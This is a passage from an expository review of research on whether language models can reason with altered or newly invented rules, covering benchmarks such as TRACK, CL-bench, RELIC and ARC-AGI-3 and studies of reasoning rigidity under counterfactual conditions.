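Feng and colleagues also traced where the reasoning first failed in each chain. Averaged over all models, between 7.9% and 14.6% of facts, depending on the domain, were the first in their chain that the reasoning failed to entail. Another 7.6% to 32.2% failed after an earlier fact in the chain had already failed. A single early error can account for several later ones, because a model that names the wrong prime minister can't apply what it has learned about the right one's family.

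### Right answers from wrong chains

A broken chain can still end at the right answer. Asked for the official language of the country that the UK prime minister governs, a model that starts from Sunak answers "English", just like a model that starts from Starmer. If every correct chain gives the right answer, then:

P(right answer) = P(chain correct) + P(chain wrong) × P(right answer, given a wrong chain)

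If 81% of the model's reasoning chains are correct and a wrong chain still reaches the right answer a quarter of the time, the model gets about 86% of answers right. If the questions are yes-or-no and a wrong chain reaches the right answer half the time, it gets about 91% right.

In TRACK, GPT-4.1-mini answered 93.7% of the Wikidata questions correctly with the facts in its context, but its joint score, which also requires the reasoning to entail every needed fact, was 70.8%. About a quarter of its correct answers therefore failed that requirement, as did about three-fifths of Llama-3.2 11B's. These figures are upper limits on the share of correct answers that were lucky, because a model also fails if it leaves a step unwritten or reaches the answer by another route. In a sample of the problems, two judge models found that only 88% of the listed facts or steps were necessary.

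When Feng and colleagues let Qwen-3 1.7B think at length before answering the math problems, its share of right answers rose from 57.6% to 75.6%, but the share of solutions in which every step was entailed fell from 66.8% to 19.3%. Since the model got more answers right, its reasoning probably didn't get worse. More likely, the text that the judge read left out many of the steps.

Other studies find the same gap between answers and steps. When Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on questions with one altered fact, their system got 68.4% of final answers right but scored 57.2% on the intermediate steps. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives an example of how this happens. The researchers gave a model a paragraph saying that the city of Greenfield is in Hancock County, Indiana, and asked which county contains Mark Dismore's birthplace. The model correctly answered "Hancock County", but when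 asked where Dismore was born, it said the question was unanswerable. It had apparently answered with a county it found in the text.

### Changing one premise and keeping the rest

Many questions require a model to set aside one remembered fact while still using others. For example, a model asked which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested this with statements about causes in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* They told GPT-4o and GPT-5 (in its "Thinking" mode) to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question one or two steps away from that assumption.

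Their premises were of four types, and the results differed sharply:

- A premise that repeated common knowledge (excessive rain causes flooding) left accuracy at 90% or more.
- A premise that added something new (excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables, so does it improve his health?) gave 60% to 75%.
- A premise that contradicted common knowledge (excessive rain makes deserts expand, so does it promote cactus growth?) gave results near the 50% expected from guessing.
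- An irrelevant premise did little harm, and GPT-5 was almost perfect.

Yamin and colleagues identify two ways a model can fail. It can ignore the context and answer from memory, or it can apply the context's premise where it is irrelevant. In the tenancy example, the first was reversion and the second was a failure of scope.

Some of the failures behind the results near 50% may be disagreements about vague questions. The prompt asked whether one event "logically" causes another and invited the model to go beyond the given statement. A sensible reader could doubt that a bigger desert makes cacti grow, or that eating vegetables is enough to make a child healthy. A language model also generated the chains of events. The contrast between premises that agree with memory and premises that contradict it is large, but we would need a test with less ambiguous answers to tell how much of it comes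 from the model reverting to memory.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the desired behaviour, helped mainly when the premises added something new. After fine-tuning on 160 counterfactual examples with worked reasoning, GPT-4o reached about 90% on those premises, but it improved only slightly on premises that contradicted common knowledge.

To find out why, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial world of entities and relations, until the models could combine two stored facts that they had never seen combined. They then fine-tuned these models to answer as if one relation had changed. The models first learned to repeat whatever entity the premise mentioned, a shortcut that gives the right answer when the premise changes the last hop. They never did well when the premise was irrelevant, although such cases made up a third of the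 training examples. The same models learned to write out their intermediate steps with 100% accuracy, so fine-tuning itself hadn't damaged them.

When Yamin and colleagues instead mixed the counterfactual examples into the original training, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest type. A network of this kind can therefore learn to override one fact and keep the others, but a frozen model can no longer be trained to do so. The small models also relied on the premise too much, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 relied on it too little. Yamin and colleagues suggest this difference arises because commercial developers train their models to stick to established facts, but they didn't test this.

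### When documents discourage hypothetical reasoning

*How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) appears at first to show that retrieval damages counterfactual reasoning. Its benchmark draws on recent research papers in artificial intelligence, governance and bioinformatics, and gives models both text passages and a knowledge graph, a network of entities linked by relations. Each of the 346 counterfactual questions asks how an outcome would change if one element in a chain of facts, such as the method or dataset a study used, were different. A language model wrote these questions.

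Qwen2.5-72B scored 83–92% on these questions, depending on the field, when it reasoned step by step without any documents. It scored 23–49% with retrieved passages, and 0–8% with only the facts directly linked to the question's subject in the graph. On ordinary multi-hop questions, retrieved passages instead raised scores from 18–26% to 35–42%.

The high scores without documents are suspicious because the source papers were newer than the model. Lin and colleagues had instructed the question-writing model to give cautious reference answers without unsupported claims. A model with no information about the paper can often match such an answer with sensible, hedged remarks about what might change. The researchers found many replies like "I don't know" among the answers based on graph facts alone. Those facts did not cover the hypothetical case, which is apparently why the model did not answer.

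The drop suggests that documents can lead a model to look for a stated answer when the problem requires reasoning. It doesn't show that the model drew false conclusions from new premises. More elaborate retrieval can avoid this problem. The Think-on-Graph 2.0 system, which searches the graph and the text together in several rounds, raised the same model's score on the counterfactual questions to between 90% and 96%.

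### Results for newer models

The models tested in TRACK were small or are now old. Yun and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took multi-hop questions with two to four hops, replaced every answer in the chain with an invented one, and had a language model rewrite the passages to match. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the expected answer 59.1% of the time with the original passages and 50.9% with the invented facts. Adding passages that led plausibly to wrong answers lowered the second score to 47.7%. The invented facts contradict the model's memory and also prevent that memory from helping, as it did on the original questions. Either effect could explain the drop from 59.1% to 50.9%.

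Scores fell on longer chains, but by less than they would have if errors had simply compounded with each hop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.5% with two hops and 31.1% with four, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.9% and 40.7%. If a constant failure rate per hop explained Gemini's two-hop score, it would have scored about 20% with four hops. Most of its failures must therefore have a cause that doesn't grow with the length of the chain. One possible cause is the scoring, which counts a correct answer as wrong if the wording differs.

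Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also make a model's reasoning look worse than it is. In MemoryAgentBench, a model reads a long numbered list of facts in which later entries contradict earlier ones, and is told that the newest entry counts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on this benchmark in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* The model got 90% of single-hop questions right but only 60% of multi-hop ones. They also checked the official answers with a simple program that applies the newest-entry rule. For 60 of the 400 multi-hop questions, the official answer could be reached only by using facts that later entries had replaced. In one list, a later entry changes India's capital from New Delhi to Grosseto, but the answer key still uses New Delhi.

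Without those 60 questions, Gemini's multi-hop score rises to 69%. Much of the remaining loss comes from the longest list (18,332 entries), where Gemini solved only 4 of the 36 multi-hop questions that the simple program solved. On the three shorter lists, with up to 4,580 entries, it solved 194 of 230 (84%). That is close to the 81% expected if each of two hops succeeded as often as a single-hop question.

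*MemTxn* (2026) describes a memory system that controls which versions of a fact a model can see, so outdated entries can be hidden. On the same benchmark, the system improved the results of all six models tested, but every model gained more on single-hop questions than on multi-hop ones. Outdated facts therefore explain only part of why models struggle with multi-hop questions.

In *KC-Bench*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, in simulated tasks where the model acts through software tools. These are the most recent models in this group of studies. The tasks contained false claims about the world, inconsistent identity details and sources from different dates. No model handled all three reliably. When a model missed a conflict, the error could carry over into its later tool calls and lead to wrong actions as well as wrong answers.

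## Can a model reason with rules it has never seen before?

A model that answers wrongly under an amended rule may have reverted to the old rule, or it may be poor at applying any rule it finds in a document. Testing it on newly invented rules helps distinguish these causes, because the model has no older version to revert to.

For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. One context describes the legal system of a fictional country, including its precedents, and the model has to decide cases under it. Others contain the rules of a new game, the syntax of a new programming language, a product manual, or measurements from which the model must work out the law they follow. The input averages about 10,400 tokens and contains all the new material a task needs, so a failure can't be due to poor retrieval.

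The experts invented some of this material, altered some real material, and took the rest from niche or very recent sources. The altered material can conflict with what a model has memorized, and the headline scores combine all three kinds. To check that the contexts were necessary, Dou and colleagues also ran the tasks without them, and the model solved fewer than 1%.

With the contexts, ten reasoning models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The table shows the percentage solved by each of five of these models.

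| Model | All tasks | Rule systems | Specialist knowledge | Procedures | Finding laws in data, and simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 19.0 | 23.7 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 17.7 | 15.5 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

Scores varied widely by kind of rule. Within the rule systems, every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory rules, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%, but most models stayed below 15% on mathematical formalisms. Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 points lower on the benchmark's legal advisory tasks than on legal and regulatory rules. The advisory tasks require a model to identify the parties, evaluate evidence and reach a professional judgment. In the tenancy case, checking which form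 M's objection needed resembles the tasks on legal and regulatory rules, while weighing M's hardship against V's interests resembles the advisory tasks.

Dou and colleagues conclude from the last column that models are worse at inferring a rule from data than at applying one given in the context. But GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, which is above its overall benchmark average. The low scores in that column come mainly from tasks with observational records and simulated environments, which may be hard for other reasons.

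### How bad is 23.7%?

The score is less damning than it looks, because the grading is very strict. For each task the experts wrote a list of yes-or-no requirements, called rubrics, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of them. There are 16.6 per task on average. If a model met each requirement with the same probability, independently of the others, then for a task of average length:

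P(task solved) = P(one rubric met)^16.6

If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each requirement independently, it would meet all the requirements of a task with the average number, 16.6, about 25% of the time (0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25). On this assumption, GPT-5.1's score of 23.7% implies that it meets about 92% of the requirements, and DeepSeek V3.2's 13.2% implies about 89%. A difference of three percentage points in how often models meet each requirement would be enough to separate the best model from the worst.

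Assuming independence probably overstates how many requirements the models meet, however, because an answer that misunderstands the context will usually fail several at once. Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)*, which collects published results, lists a system built on GPT-5-mini with a solve rate of 26% and a rubric accuracy of 63.4%. If its failures had been independent, it would have solved about one task in 2,000. The solve rates on that page are all multiples of 2%, which suggests a sample of about 50 tasks, but sampling error could not plausibly explain so large a gap. So a model that solves a quarter of the tasks may be meeting far fewer than 92% of the requirements, with some answers entirely right and others wrong in many places.

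Some of the requirements concern format, and between 33% and 46% of the failures, depending on the model, involved a format error. Failed answers often had other errors too, so we can't tell from these figures how many failed on format alone. CL-bench gives a badly laid out answer the same zero as a wrong verdict, although these are very different failures to someone who wants to know whether a model has understood a new statute.

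GPT-5.1 graded only the final answers, not the reasoning before them, according to the benchmark's code repository, Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench family*. Dou and colleagues report that its judgments agreed with those of two other models more than 90% of the time, and that human annotators found more than 90% of a sample of 100 judgments accurate. Both figures are weaker evidence when most answers fail. If two graders both reject 75 answers out of 100, both accept 15 and disagree on 10, they agree 90% of the time but disagree on 10 of the 25 answers that at least one of them accepts. The benchmark also has no human score for comparison, because the experts who wrote a context can't serve as unbiased test-takers and other people may lack the background to follow it.

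### What goes wrong

Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type: 55% to 66% involved ignoring part of the context, and 60% to 66% involved misusing it. The stronger models ignored the context less often than the weaker ones but misused it about as often. Their better scores therefore seem to come more from finding information in the context than from applying it correctly.

One failed answer contained both errors. The context was the manual for an invented fleet of delivery drones. A user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and demanded a function that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual lists no such function. But the safe alternative it wrote left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and didn't specify which drone would fly or where. The answer met two of the four requirements. Writing a compliant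 workflow is harder than looking up one function, because the model has to check every step against the manual's other requirements, including steps the user never mentioned.

Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%, and for GPT-5.2 the extra effort made no difference or lowered the score in several subcategories. All five models for which Dou and colleagues plot the trend scored lower on longer inputs, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost more than 20 points between the shortest and the longest.

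### Many rules, or many steps

A long context makes it harder both to pick out the rule that applies and to carry out the reasoning. Two other benchmarks use rules that a child could apply individually, which makes it easier to examine these two tasks separately.

*Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) introduces RuleWorld, a collection of 4.94 million invented rules that never contradict one another. For example, one rule is that if X is happy, X will go to the forest, and another is that anyone who enters a forest catches fire. Common sense doesn't help with either. Some questions need one rule, some need up to eight rules applied separately, and some need a chain of up to four steps in which each conclusion triggers the next rule.

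The two rules above show why chains are hard for a retrieval system. If the question is what will become of Mia, who is happy, a search for similar passages may find the rule about happiness. But the question doesn't mention a forest, and the rule about forests becomes relevant only after the first inference, so a system that searches only once, at the start, will probably miss it. The definition of text form that the new Section 574b relies on is easy to miss for the same reason.

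Yu and colleagues found that existing models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, struggled when the pool of rules was large. They built DynaRule, which stores the rules in the model's working memory as numerical keys and values and lets the model select rules again before each new step of its answer. With 10,000 rules, DynaRule ranked a correct rule first more than 85% of the time, and it beat the best competing method at finding rules by more than 60 points. Average accuracy on the questions rose by up to 19 points. Choosing the right rule was evidently a large part of the problem, but probably not all of it, because accuracy improved much less than rule selection did.

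However, DynaRule combines retrieval with training. Yu and colleagues kept the main network frozen but trained small added components and the model's input embeddings on examples from the same benchmark, so some of the gain may come from practice with this kind of question.

The other benchmark gives the model every rule it needs from the start. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generates random grammars and tests whether a model can tell if a grammar produces a given string of invented words. In a tiny example, S may become A followed by B, A may become C followed by D, B may become E followed by F, and C, D, E and F each stand for one word. This grammar produces "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not the same words with the first two swapped. The grammars in the test have up to 500 rules for combining symbols, and the strings have up to 50 words. Because each grammar is random, a model has almost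 certainly never seen it before.

A correct method has been known for decades, and the work it takes is easy to estimate:

work ≈ number of rules × (length of string)³

That is 20,000 units for 20 rules and 10 words, and 62.5 million, about 3,000 times as much, for 500 rules and 50 words. A model that follows the method should write far more reasoning for the second problem.

Petty and colleagues tested eight models in April and May 2025, including OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Most did well on small grammars and short strings, but on the larger grammars all eight fell to nearly the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Beyond a certain difficulty, they also wrote less reasoning. In the reasoning that the researchers could read, models switched from working through the grammar systematically to relying on unsound shortcuts and guesses. The researchers call this "quiet quitting"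 because OpenAI doesn't show users the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, and a guess looks the same as a worked-out answer.

These models are now well over a year old, so the point at which they failed is weak evidence about current ones. Their success on small grammars is more informative here. They applied those rules correctly, even though the rules were just as new as the ones in the large grammars, where the models failed because of the amount of work. A tenancy question that depends on three or four provisions is much closer to the small grammars, provided someone has already picked out the provisions.

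### Learning the rules of a game by playing it

CL-bench's published results are from February 2026, and models have changed a great deal since. A companion benchmark, CL-bench Life, replaces the expert documents with group chats, personal notes and activity logs. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports that GPT-5.5 scored highest of twelve models on it, at 22.2%. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 0.43% in May on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models are not told the rules. By November, its successors had reached a perfect score on that test.

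*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player sees the grid and has a handful of possible actions, but receives no instructions or stated goal. It has to find out by experiment what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers, cultural symbols and resemblance to existing games. People can solve all the games.

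The score measures efficiency as well as success. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that a player earns credit only for completed levels, earns more for later levels, and loses credit for using more actions than a human baseline. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) adds that the penalty is quadratic, so a player that uses ten times as many actions as the baseline keeps about 1% of the credit for that level. The frontier models that scored below 1% in March may therefore have completed more than 1% of the levels.

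Even so, scores rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100.00% on the adapted setup in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

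Most of this rise came from new models with new weights, so it shows that training can produce a network that is better at learning rules from its context. It can't show what context does for a frozen network, but the comparison between the two setups can, because both use the same model and differ only in the information it carries from one move to the next.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two test setups. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. It scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" and 62.7% with the maximum. In the adapted setup, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses it when it grows too long. The model then scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting. Keeping earlier reasoning available therefore raised the score much more than thinking longer about each move.

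*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the model could keep its reasoning, it completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer and rejects only setups built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

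GPT-6 Astra's visible notes show some of what it was carrying forward. It wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for positions and planned moves, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In another setup that let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze game, extended the program when guards and patrols appeared, and wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened on the grid. With the adapted setup at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. That is hard to explain as trial and error, because a player that tries things blindly uses more actions than a person.

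A frozen model can now work out unstated rules, keep them in its context and plan with them. It is less clear how far this ability carries over to documents. In a game, the next move usually reveals a misunderstood rule, because the grid changes in a way the model didn't predict. A statute gives no such feedback, so a model can misread a clause and build a whole argument on it with no sign of the mistake. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. The drone manual from CL-bench is in some ways the harder test, because an answer can leave out a mandatory step and still look complete.

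Not all recent models can reason with rules they have never seen before. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October, scored 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3, although it solved 89% of the puzzles in the first ARC benchmark, where the player infers a pattern from a few solved examples.

### Is only the knowledge new?

According to Dou and colleagues, the context in their benchmark supplies new knowledge and the model supplies the ability to reason with it. This is close to the modest sense of updating how a model reasons, in which the model applies an existing ability to a new premise.

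The run without contexts supports the first half of this description. Models solved fewer than 1% of the tasks unaided, so the contexts did contain something they lacked. The second half is a plausible interpretation, but no experiment in CL-bench tests it by holding the knowledge fixed and varying the ability. Legal provisions and mathematical formalisms were both new to the models, yet the scores on them differed by a factor of two or more. A natural explanation is that training gives models a lot of practice in looking things up in rulebooks and much less in reasoning within an unfamiliar formal system. The mathematical tasks may also be harder or have stricter rubrics. RELIC fits the description even better, since the models could apply new rules until the procedure became too long.

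The division is less clear when the new material is itself a method. The manual for the drone fleet prescribes an order of steps, and a new notation can make a problem easier to solve. Astra's shorthand seems to have worked like this, since its notes from early moves shaped how it planned later ones. However, Astra wrote those notes itself, using abilities already in its weights. The experiment doesn't test whether reading the notes would improve the play of a model that could not have written them, which is what we would need to know about retrieved methods.

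The ARC Prize Foundation was more pessimistic in April 2026. It argued that models, unlike humans, reason well only in domains that their training covered thoroughly and where a program could check the answers. If that is right, how well a model reasons about a new document depends heavily on the document's subject. Models' scores on the games in the following months count against a strong version of the claim, because the games were designed so that knowledge of any subject would be useless.

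They don't refute it, because a game can have new rules and still be of a familiar kind. The foundation believes that developers' models had already seen many puzzles resembling its two earlier benchmarks, whether by design or not. Its evidence was that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour numbering while solving such a puzzle, although the prompt didn't mention it. Developers may since have trained models on many small games of discovery, and a model with that practice would do well on the next one without being equally good at learning, say, an unfamiliar accounting standard. A fairer test of that kind of learning would need new rules in a field where models have had little practice, and scores from competent people for comparison.

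## What happens when a familiar rule is altered?

Unlike an invented rule, an altered rule has an older version that a model can fall back on. To measure the effect of this, researchers change one convention in a kind of problem that models already solve well, then compare scores on the two versions. They call the changed version a *counterfactual task*.

For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine. Base nine uses the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, which is written as 0 with 1 to carry. In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, which gives another 0 and a carried 1. To check this in base ten, 27 in base nine is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and they add up to 81, which is 9 × 9, or 100 in base nine.

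The procedure is the same in both bases except for the number at which a column carries. A model that knows the general procedure should do nearly as well in base nine as in base ten. A model that has mostly memorised base-ten sums will answer 89, even though base nine has no digit 9.

### The 2023 experiments

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, testing GPT-4 and three other models of the time on 11 tasks. Besides changing the number base, they had the models run programs in an imaginary version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and draw conclusions from premises that contradict common sense.

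A model could fail such a task because it had missed the change, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check to each task, an easier question whose answer is different under the new convention. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. After 18 comes 19 in base ten but 20 in base nine. The check is like asking a model to restate an amended law rather than apply it. The table shows GPT-4's scores, in percent, when the prompt told it to think step by step.

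| Task | Usual version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition (base nine) | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Running programs (counting from 1) | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging chess openings (pieces swapped) | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Logic (premises against common sense) | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

If errors in interpreting the base explained the whole drop in addition accuracy, GPT-4 would have scored about 88% (90% of 98.2%), not 38.6%. In chess, it always located the swapped pieces correctly, but its accuracy in judging the openings was little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

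GPT-4 did better under altered conventions that are commonly used. It scored 74.0% in base sixteen and 60.2% in base eight, which programmers use, compared with 56.5% in base eleven and 38.6% in base nine, although nine and eleven are closer to ten. Practice evidently helps, but errors from a lack of practice don't necessarily show a return to base ten, since someone who rarely adds in base nine can make other mistakes too.

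Wu and colleagues placed reasoning and reciting on a continuum. Models did better than chance on most altered tasks, and models that were better at the usual version of a task were mostly better at the altered version too. Whatever made the usual version harder also tended to make the altered version harder. For example, going from two-digit to four-digit numbers lowered GPT-4's score from 98.2% to 83.4% in base ten and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base nine.

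They took the steeper fall in base nine as a sign that GPT-4 had memorised base-ten sums, because a memorised answer doesn't get harder with length. Accumulating errors could also explain the steeper fall. If GPT-4 got each base-nine column right 62% of the time, it would score 38% on two-digit sums and 15% on four-digit sums, very close to the actual figures. The fit is worse for three-digit sums, where the predicted score is 24% and GPT-4 scored 32%.

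Worked examples in the prompt closed most of the gap. With 16 of them, GPT-4's base-nine score rose to 88.4%. Its weights had not changed, so it was already capable of most of these sums, but only naming the base had not brought out that ability.

### Altered competition problems and puzzles

Reasoning models write out far more steps than GPT-4 did, which gives them more chances both to apply a new condition and to depart from it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested them on altered versions of well-known problems. One language model proposed unusual conditions for problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and MATH500, a standard test collection. A second model and a human reviewer discarded variants that were contradictory or unsolvable, or that had the same answer as the original, which left 84 of 1,100.

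The researchers also wrote 80 altered puzzles, many of which are trivial because of the change. In a classic puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds month after month and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. One reasoning model rejected this reading as too trivial, interpreted the phrase as "temporarily infertile" and produced the Fibonacci sequence.

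Jang and colleagues compared models with and without long reasoning. Their main score leaves out attempts in which the model never took in the new condition, as judged by another model from the first 15 paragraphs of reasoning:

score = attempts that noted the condition and were correct / attempts that noted the condition

The table shows this score as a percentage, first without long reasoning and then with it. For DeepSeek, it compares V3 with R1, the reasoning model built on V3.

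| Model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 46.2 / 24.1 | 55.5 / 27.5 | 74.2 / 38.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54.7 / 49.1 | 60.7 / 48.6 | 66.2 / 51.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.8 / 57.0 | 41.5 / 40.4 | 80.0 / 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6 / 50.5 | 56.6 / 56.4 | 70.1 / 69.4 |

Jang and colleagues call the tendency to fall back on a familiar solution *reasoning rigidity*. It was severe in Qwen3, but long reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini on two of the three sets, or to Claude on the mathematics. So long reasoning does not seem to make rigidity inevitable. Several of the smaller differences may be chance, since each figure has an error margin of roughly three to eight points.

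The written reasoning went wrong in three ways. Some models kept trying new interpretations until they abandoned the plain one ("interpretation overload"). Some assumed the problem contained a typing or translation error ("input distrust"). For example, one model was told that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, took this for a typo, and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Others followed only part of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent part ("partial instruction attention").

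To see when this happened, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then fell sharply. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the share of such paragraphs grew as the reasoning went on. This is consistent with a slip back to the old rule becoming part of the context for every later step.

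### Hidden exceptions in games

In those experiments, the prompt stated the new condition. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, hid the altered rules, so models had to infer them from records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games. A chess record had 10 to 12 moves on a board with eight types of piece. Some pieces followed ordinary rules, such as moving one square in any direction, while others followed special rules, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. In one of the altered card games, a hand of five consecutive prime numbers had a special rank.

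Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. Jin and colleagues found the same direction in all four games. They traced the failures to asking the wrong intermediate question, answering it wrongly, or stopping at the wrong point, and described the process with an equation:

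new error = (1 − γα) × old error − γ × noise

Here γ is how far the model revises its belief at each step, and α is how well the intermediate question bears on the real problem. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, each step shrinks the error to 60% of its size, ignoring noise. If the question is misleading, with α = −0.2, each step makes the error 10% larger, so more reasoning moves the model further from the answer. The equation describes how extra steps could do harm, but Jin and colleagues assumed its form, so it doesn't establish that this is what happened.

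The comparison also mixes reasoning with other differences between models. It pairs a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-Max, and Grok-3-Mini with Grok-2. Smaller models may be worse at finding hidden rules. The general claim that reasoning hurts this ability hasn't held up, since GPT-6 Astra did much better on the hidden-rule games of ARC-AGI-3 with maximum reasoning effort than with none. But those games avoid familiar rules, so they don't test whether a model notices an exception to a rule it already knows.

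### When should a model give up its default?

In the puzzle game Baba Is You, the rules are blocks of words that the player can push around. Breaking up the line "WALL IS STOP", for example, lets the player walk through walls (*Code over Words*, 2026). *Code over Words* found that language models kept acting on familiar physics after the rules had changed, according to Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They then built a simpler world to find out how training affects this behavior.

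In their world, a key usually opens a locked chest, and a hammer lies beside it. A working key still fails one time in five. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A player who sees the key fail can't tell bad luck from a changed lock. If a share v of locks has changed, then after k failures:

probability that the lock has changed = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ)

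With v = 5%, this probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. When only one try remains, the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes 44%. An ideal player therefore tries the key twice before switching, so sticking with the default after one failure is good judgment here rather than rigidity.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million games played by a simulated player who followed this formula. The models learned to imitate this player closely, giving the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model plays each puzzle several times and training strengthens whatever it did in the more successful attempts. This made the models more decisive, lowering the hammer's probability to 10% after one failure and raising it to 77% after two.

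But when the original games showed a timely switch in no more than one of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned it, because training can't reward an action that the model never tries. Reinforcement learning instead made the key more likely and cut the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half.

The number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switched and won predicted whether a run learned to switch. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before. Most runs learned to switch for all nine tested rules or for none, so the successful runs seem to have acquired a general readiness to abandon a failing default rather than a list of separate exceptions.

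This may explain the rigidity that Jang and colleagues saw. If a model's training problems seldom reward departing from the standard solution, reinforcement learning will strengthen that solution. But Jang and colleagues did not identify which part of the training was responsible, and the key-and-hammer models had at most 85 million parameters and were trained only on these games. The models' only evidence that the lock had changed was that an action kept failing. They were given no document describing the change, so the experiment can't show how readily a model abandons a default after reading that it should.

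### Which findings still hold?

The most recent large commercial models in these studies appear in *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and six others. The study changed a few words in 30 popular riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation.

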